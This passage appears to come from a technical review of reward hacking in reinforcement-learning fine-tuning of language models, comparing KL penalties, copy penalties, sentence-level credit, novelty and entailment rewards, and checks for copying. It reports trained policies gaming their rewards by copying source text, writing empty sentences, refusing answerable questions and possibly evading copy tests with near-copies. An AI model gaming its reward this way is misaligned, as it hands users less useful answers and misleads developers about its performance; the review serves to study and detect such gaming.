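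The researchers trained the models with GRPO for one pass over 3,689 questions, sampling eight answers to each. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. An "empty" sentence is one the checker accepts given only the question, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The last column shows the share of the expected short answers that appear in the model's response.

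| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

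Without a penalty, the policy learned to give very short answers made up mostly of copied text, and 81% of its answers contained no sentence of its own. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 kept copying at its starting level. This effect is larger than one might expect from so small a weight, perhaps because copying raised the reward much less here than in the worked examples about the penalty. But the policy still raised its reward by refusing more than twice as many questions as before and giving shorter, less informative answers.

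The same penalty didn't stop copying from increasing in the two Llama models. On ASQA, the copy share rose from 45.4% to 50.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 49.3% to 57.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. Without the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B failed in a different way. Its answers averaged 7.6 words, and its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." The reward reached 99.8 and the copy share fell to 4.6%, the lowest of any run, but the answers contained only 0.5% of the expected information.

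The researchers trained with only one nonzero KL weight. They argue that no other weight would help, because a larger one reduces the gain in reward along with the copying. This argument is too strong if the aim is only to keep copying within a few points of its starting level. A large enough weight could do that, although it would also reduce useful learning.

The copy penalty subtracts the copy share, multiplied by a weight, from the reward. The weight was the difference between $s_c$ and $s_a$ on the training questions, which was 0.071 for Qwen3.5-9B, so that a copied sentence would receive no more reward on average than an authored one. The penalty cut copying sharply, but the policy then refused nearly two thirds of the questions. A refusal contains no copied text, and the checker seems to have accepted many refusals as supported, since the share of empty sentences rose at almost the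 same rate as refusals. Across all models and datasets, 47% of the refusals under the copy penalty were for questions that the passages answered at least in part.

The copy penalty did less damage to the other models. The next table shows averages over five question sets, three of which the researchers kept out of training. Each cell gives the copy share, then the refusal rate. Every trained policy in the table had the KL penalty, and the last column shows the researchers' own method.

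| Model | Before training | KL penalty only | Copy penalty added | Authored-sentence credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28% / 5% | 27% / 23% | 6% / 80% | 22% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30% / 5% | 23% / 44% | 20% / 28% | 24% / 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% / 5% | 41% / 4% | 16% / 7% | 25% / 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40% / 4% | 49% / 3% | 19% / 8% | 25% / 2% |

On the Llama models, the copy penalty more than halved copying and raised refusals by only two or three points. Llama-3.1-8B also wrote more supported sentences of its own, 1.4 per answer, up from 1.1 before training. However, its answers were about a fifth shorter, and on ASQA they contained 28% of the expected short answers, down from 35%. A copy penalty can therefore reduce copying with moderate side effects in some models and make another nearly useless. Each penalty result comes from a single training run, so some of the variation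 between models may be chance.

### Credit for sentences the model wrote itself

The researchers' own method, authored-sentence credit, changes GRPO in two ways. It first gives every sentence its own credit. The credit is zero if the sentence is copied, if the checker accepts it from the question alone, or if the checker's probability $p$ that the passages support it is 0.5 or less. For any other sentence, the credit is

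$$1-\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

which gives 0.58 at a probability of 0.75 and 0.93 at 0.95. The policy therefore earns more for claims that the checker is sure about.

The second change is that GRPO compares sentences instead of whole answers. Suppose one answer has two supported sentences that the model wrote itself and one copied sentence, while another has two supported sentences that the model wrote itself and one unsupported sentence. All three sentences of the first answer pass the checker, so ordinary GRPO gives each of them an advantage of +1 and each sentence of the second answer −1, which reinforces the copied sentence and discourages two good ones. With authored-sentence credit, if the checker is certain about every sentence, the four good sentences each get +0.71, and the copied and unsupported ones each get −1.41.

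This problem was common in practice. The researchers calculated how ordinary GRPO would change the probability of sentences in the untrained models' answers. Among the sentences whose probability would change, it would make 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the good ones more likely, so it barely distinguished between them.

Authored-sentence credit reduced copying in all 20 combinations of model and question set, without raising refusals or shortening answers by more than the 15% the researchers allowed. At the median, the error rate of the model's own sentences fell by 38% and the number of supported sentences it wrote rose by 46%. The reduction in copying depended on the test for copying. When the researchers removed it for Qwen3.5-9B, the average copy share rose to 33%, above the starting model's 28%.

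Much of this evaluation relied on other language models, but people checked part of it. On 250 questions, annotators found that 33.2% of the sampled sentences from Llama-3.1-8B were unsupported before training and 24.8% after. In 75 blind comparisons of whole answers, drawn from all four models, they preferred the trained model's answer 22 times and the original model's answer 12 times, and the other 41 were ties. The gain in accuracy is fairly convincing, but the evidence that readers like the answers better is weaker.

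The test for copying only finds verbatim matches, so a policy could learn to evade it by changing a few words. The researchers checked for this and found that sentences with a copy share just below the limit became less common after training. Near-copies, identified by a high ROUGE-L score against a sentence in the passages, became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations. A policy might still learn this evasion in a longer run. The method also gives no credit for a justified refusal. On questions that the starting model had rightly refused, an automatic judge usually preferred the refusal to the trained model's answer.

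Nobody seems to have tried the method with ROUGE. A developer could stop counting words that match the reference text when they appear in a passage copied from the source. That would remove the reward for copying the source, but it would also penalise a policy for choosing a sentence that the editor also quoted. Extending the copy test to the reference text would make no sense, because ROUGE rewards matches with the reference.

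### The missing test with ROUGE

A search found no experiment that trained a text generator on ROUGE with and without a KL penalty and measured copying in both cases. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Extractive Legal Summarization* (2021), one of several studies that come close, reports that removing a KL term from a reward based partly on ROUGE lowered ROUGE-1 from 25.70 to 24.83. However, its system builds summaries from whole sentences in the document, so it copies with or without the term.

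*RL4F* combines ROUGE with a KL penalty, but its policy writes feedback, and ROUGE scores the revision that another model makes from that feedback. Kryściński and colleagues measured copying under a ROUGE reward without a KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues found heavy copying with a KL penalty, but their reward came from human preferences. Measuring how the penalty affects copying under a ROUGE reward would require training the same starting model on ROUGE with several penalty weights, including zero, and reporting the copy share and summary length for each.

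### Likelihood training and rewards for new phrases

Mixing likelihood training into the objective is an older way to restrain a ROUGE-trained policy. It kept sentences complete for Paulus and colleagues, but it does not reliably do even that. When Scialom and colleagues combined a ROUGE-L reward with likelihood training, three raters scored the summaries 2.14 for readability on average, compared with 7.07 for the model before reinforcement learning. The summaries often began sensibly and then became meaningless.

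There is even less reason to expect likelihood training to prevent copying. Kryściński and colleagues' summariser already copied heavily after likelihood training alone, so more of that training would mostly preserve the copying.

Kryściński and colleagues added a novelty reward when training the policy, equal to the share of distinct three-word sequences in the summary that don't occur in the article. They gave ROUGE-L a weight of 0.9 and novelty a weight of 0.1.

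| Model and reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Four-word sequences not in article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model, ROUGE-L | 41.02 | 38.13 | 32.5% |
| Basic model, ROUGE-L and novelty | 40.61 | 38.06 | 50.6% |
| With extra language model, ROUGE-L | 41.06 | 38.01 | 26.3% |
| With extra language model, ROUGE-L and novelty | 40.72 | 38.14 | 46.9% |

This is the clearest reduction in copying under a ROUGE reward, and it lowered ROUGE-1 by less than half a point. The small weight was enough because new wording barely reduced the ROUGE part of the reward. In the basic model, the share of new three-word sequences rose by 15.7 points, which adds about 0.016 to the reward, while the drop in ROUGE-L subtracts less than 0.001.

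The novelty reward can't distinguish a good paraphrase from a mistake, since both contain phrases that aren't in the article. When Kryściński and colleagues inserted random words into the basic model's summaries, the share of new words rose from 2.5% to 3.1%, and ROUGE-1 fell by only 0.6 points. They also multiplied novelty by the length of the summary relative to the reference text, so that very short summaries wouldn't score highly. But this doubles the novelty reward for a summary twice as long as the reference text, which could encourage padding.

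One published summary may show an easy way to earn a novelty reward. Two of its four sentences begin with the label "new:", which makes the sequences containing it count as new without any rephrasing. One example isn't enough to establish that the reward caused this.

Five people rated 100 summaries from the version with the extra language model. The summaries averaged 6.35 out of 10 for readability, compared with 6.76 and 6.79 for two earlier systems that copied far more, and scored about the same as those systems for relevance. Copying evidently didn't bother the raters much. They didn't see summaries from the same model trained without the novelty reward, so something other than that reward may have caused the small loss of readability.

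### Balancing several rewards

A novelty reward or copy penalty works only if it has enough influence on training, and its nominal weight doesn't determine that. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, examined what happens when GRPO adds several rewards together and then normalises the total. The reward that varies most within a group has the most influence on which outputs GRPO reinforces. If two rewards are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the correlation between the first reward and the advantage is

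$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}$$

If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with their sum are 0.20 and 0.98, so a policy trained on the sum learns almost entirely from the second reward. MO-GRPO normalises each reward separately within each group of sampled outputs before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English into Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, the metric trained on human ratings, and the other measured how easy the Japanese was to read. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with the starting model's. The results for Llama-3.2-3B were:

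| Training | BLEURT | Readability | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Readability varied more than BLEURT, and ordinary GRPO optimized readability until the policy stopped writing Japanese. In one example, the policy produced a simplified version of the English source sentence, which resembles copying, although Ichihara and colleagues didn't measure copying. When they trained the same model to translate into Chinese, the share of outputs in a language other than Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7% under GRPO and fell to 5.6% under MO-GRPO.

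Correcting the reward worked nearly as well. When the team heavily penalised outputs that weren't in Chinese, the share of such outputs fell to 1.2% under GRPO and 0.6% under MO-GRPO, and the two methods' win rates were similar, at 71.5% and 74.0%. Better balancing therefore helps most when one of the rewards has a fault that the others could correct.

No weighting of ROUGE and BERTScore discourages a model from copying a leaked reference text, because copying it maximises both scores. Balancing the two could still make copying from the source less rewarding where BERTScore favours paraphrases but would otherwise have little influence on the combined reward.

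Normalising each reward separately could strengthen a copy penalty that varies too little to matter. It also cancels any weight applied beforehand, so a penalty multiplied by 0.07 would count as much as the main reward. A developer would therefore have to set the penalty's weight after normalising. Ichihara and colleagues gave all rewards equal weight and left other weightings to future work.

### Rewards based on questions and entailment

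Another approach replaces word overlap with a measure of the information in the summary. Scialom and colleagues removed a name from a sentence in the article and had a question-answering model recover it from the summary. They scored the summary by the accuracy of the model's answers and by the probability it gave to the correct ones. The probability score had a rank correlation of 0.33 with human ratings of readability and 0.31 with ratings of relevance, compared with 0.13 and 0.18 for ROUGE-L.

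They then trained a summariser on a combination of both scores and ROUGE-L, using weights they had fitted to human ratings. Three people rated summaries of 50 articles.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 42.24 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 45.62 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Question-answering and ROUGE-L, equal weights | 43.36 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Question-answering and ROUGE-L, fitted weights | 42.71 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
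| Human-written summaries | | 7.27 | 7.40 |

The question-answering rewards improved relevance, with no clear loss of readability when the weights were fitted. Part of their advantage over the ROUGE policy may come from likelihood training, which made up half of the total weight in these runs and possibly much less in the ROUGE run.

Scialom and colleagues don't report how much the trained policies copied. Their reward may well encourage copying from the article, because a name hidden in a sentence is easiest to recover from a summary that repeats that sentence. The question-answering scores use only the article, so they don't reward copying a leaked reference text, but the ROUGE-L part of the reward still does.

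Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, did measure copying. Their reward was a trained classifier's log probability that the article entails the summary, meaning that the summary must be true if the article is. They started from T5-XXL, a large language model already trained by imitation to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles from the XSum dataset, and tried two weights for the KL penalty. The last column gives the share of summaries that human raters found fully supported by the article.

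| Training | ROUGE-1 | Summary words found in article | Copied span length (approx. words) | Summary length | Supported, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 45.3 | 68.9% | 0.79 | 21.7 | 27.3% |
| Entailment, larger KL weight | 44.8 | 72.1% | 0.91 | 20.1 | 39.0% |
| Entailment, smaller KL weight | 41.8 | 75.0% | 0.98 | 17.7 | 56.6% |

Accuracy doubled with the smaller KL weight, while copied spans stayed very short. Raters also found these summaries more concise and better at covering the article's main point. This is a much better result than *Copying Is Not Grounding* found with a similar reward, probably in part because the starting model hardly copied. When the starting model rarely copies, a KL penalty keeps the policy close to that behavior. On Reddit posts, where the starting model already copied longer spans, the spans grew slightly, from 3.86 to 4.14.

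The experiment doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. Roit and colleagues changed both the KL weight and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, and they don't report results without a penalty. The larger KL weight coincided with slightly less copying but a much smaller improvement in accuracy.

These rewards depend on trained models, and a policy can exploit a trained model's mistakes. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, describe three ways in which a metric learned from human annotations can give high scores to bad text:

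- Annotation errors may happen to favour some pattern, which the metric then learns to reward.
- A pattern may really accompany good texts in the training data without making them good.
- The policy may begin to write texts unlike any that the metric learned from, where its scores are unreliable.

A metric with all these faults can still be accurate on a fixed test set, because the harmful patterns are rare until reinforcement learning makes them common. An entailment or question-answering reward is therefore not necessarily safe just because it agrees with human judgments better than ROUGE does. Under a support reward, the policy will copy even if the checker judges every copied sentence correctly, because a supported sentence earns the same reward whether the policy copied it or wrote it.

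### Keeping reference texts out of the input

All of these methods change the reward for copying. A simpler way to prevent copying of a leaked reference text is to keep it out of prompts, retrieved passages and tool outputs. XSum, for example, uses the opening sentence of each BBC article as the reference text and only the rest of the article as the source text. If the opening sentence had stayed in the source, a policy could have earned a perfect ROUGE score by copying it every time.

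Removing the opening sentence from the source often removes facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. Roit and colleagues' raters found that the remaining text fully supported only 23.6% of XSum's reference texts. A ROUGE reward on this dataset therefore encourages the policy to guess the missing facts. Developers who remove a leaked sentence should check that the remaining source still supports the reference text.

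Retrieval needs a similar filter. A program can compare each retrieved passage with the reference text and reject any passage that contains nearly all of it. Rejecting every passage that shares some wording with the reference would usually remove the article itself, which the policy needs, because an editor's summary normally reuses phrases from the article. The leaks in *Avalon-M1* showed that the filter also has to cover error messages and feedback on failed attempts.

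Cleaning the training data does less to reduce copying from the source. *Copying Is Not Grounding* reports two runs of DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. With ordinary pairs, the copy share of Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA rose from 38.8% to 53.4%. The second run used only pairs in which both answers copied almost equally, so that no pair directly favoured copying. The copy share still rose, to 44.9%. A likely reason is that the checker accepts sentences more often the closer they are to the passages, even when they aren't verbatim copies. Among sentences the model wrote itself, the checker accepted 91% of the closest third and 75% of the most distant third.

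### Checks that expose copying

A developer should measure the copy share against the source text and the reference text separately, because the two figures indicate different problems. Matches with the source are easier to interpret because the starting model's copy share provides a baseline. Matches with the reference text are ambiguous, because the policy may have copied a sentence from the source that the editor also used. Counting long sequences that appear in the output and the reference text but not in the source is more informative. Apart from names and stock phrases, a policy should rarely produce these unless the reference text has leaked to it or it has memorised the text. The developer could then remove or replace the suspected leak to test whether the policy depends on it.

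The Llama model that wrote "A film was made." shows why copy share needs to be read together with length and refusals. *Copying Is Not Grounding* flags a policy if its copy share, refusal rate or share of empty sentences rises more than three points above the starting model's, or if its answers fall below 85% of their original length. This rule flagged 55 of the 60 results for the other training methods. The exact limits matter, since a ten-point margin would have flagged only 29, but they catch policies that have replaced copying with refusals, empty sentences or shorter answers.

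Running the checks during training also helps. In its run without a penalty, Qwen3.5-9B's answers had become shorter within the first quarter, and its copy share had passed 70% by the middle, so a developer could have stopped the run long before the end.

Finally, the developer should use a metric that played no part in training and that measures a different quality. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, a second support checker did not expose the failures, and the share of the unpenalised Qwen policy's own sentences that it approved rose from 82.5% to 96.1%. A search for expected short answers did expose them, because short copied sentences often left those answers out. BERTScore would be a poor independent check on a policy trained on ROUGE, since copying the reference text maximises both. Questions about the article's main facts would be better, along with people comparing a sample of the outputs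 with their sources.
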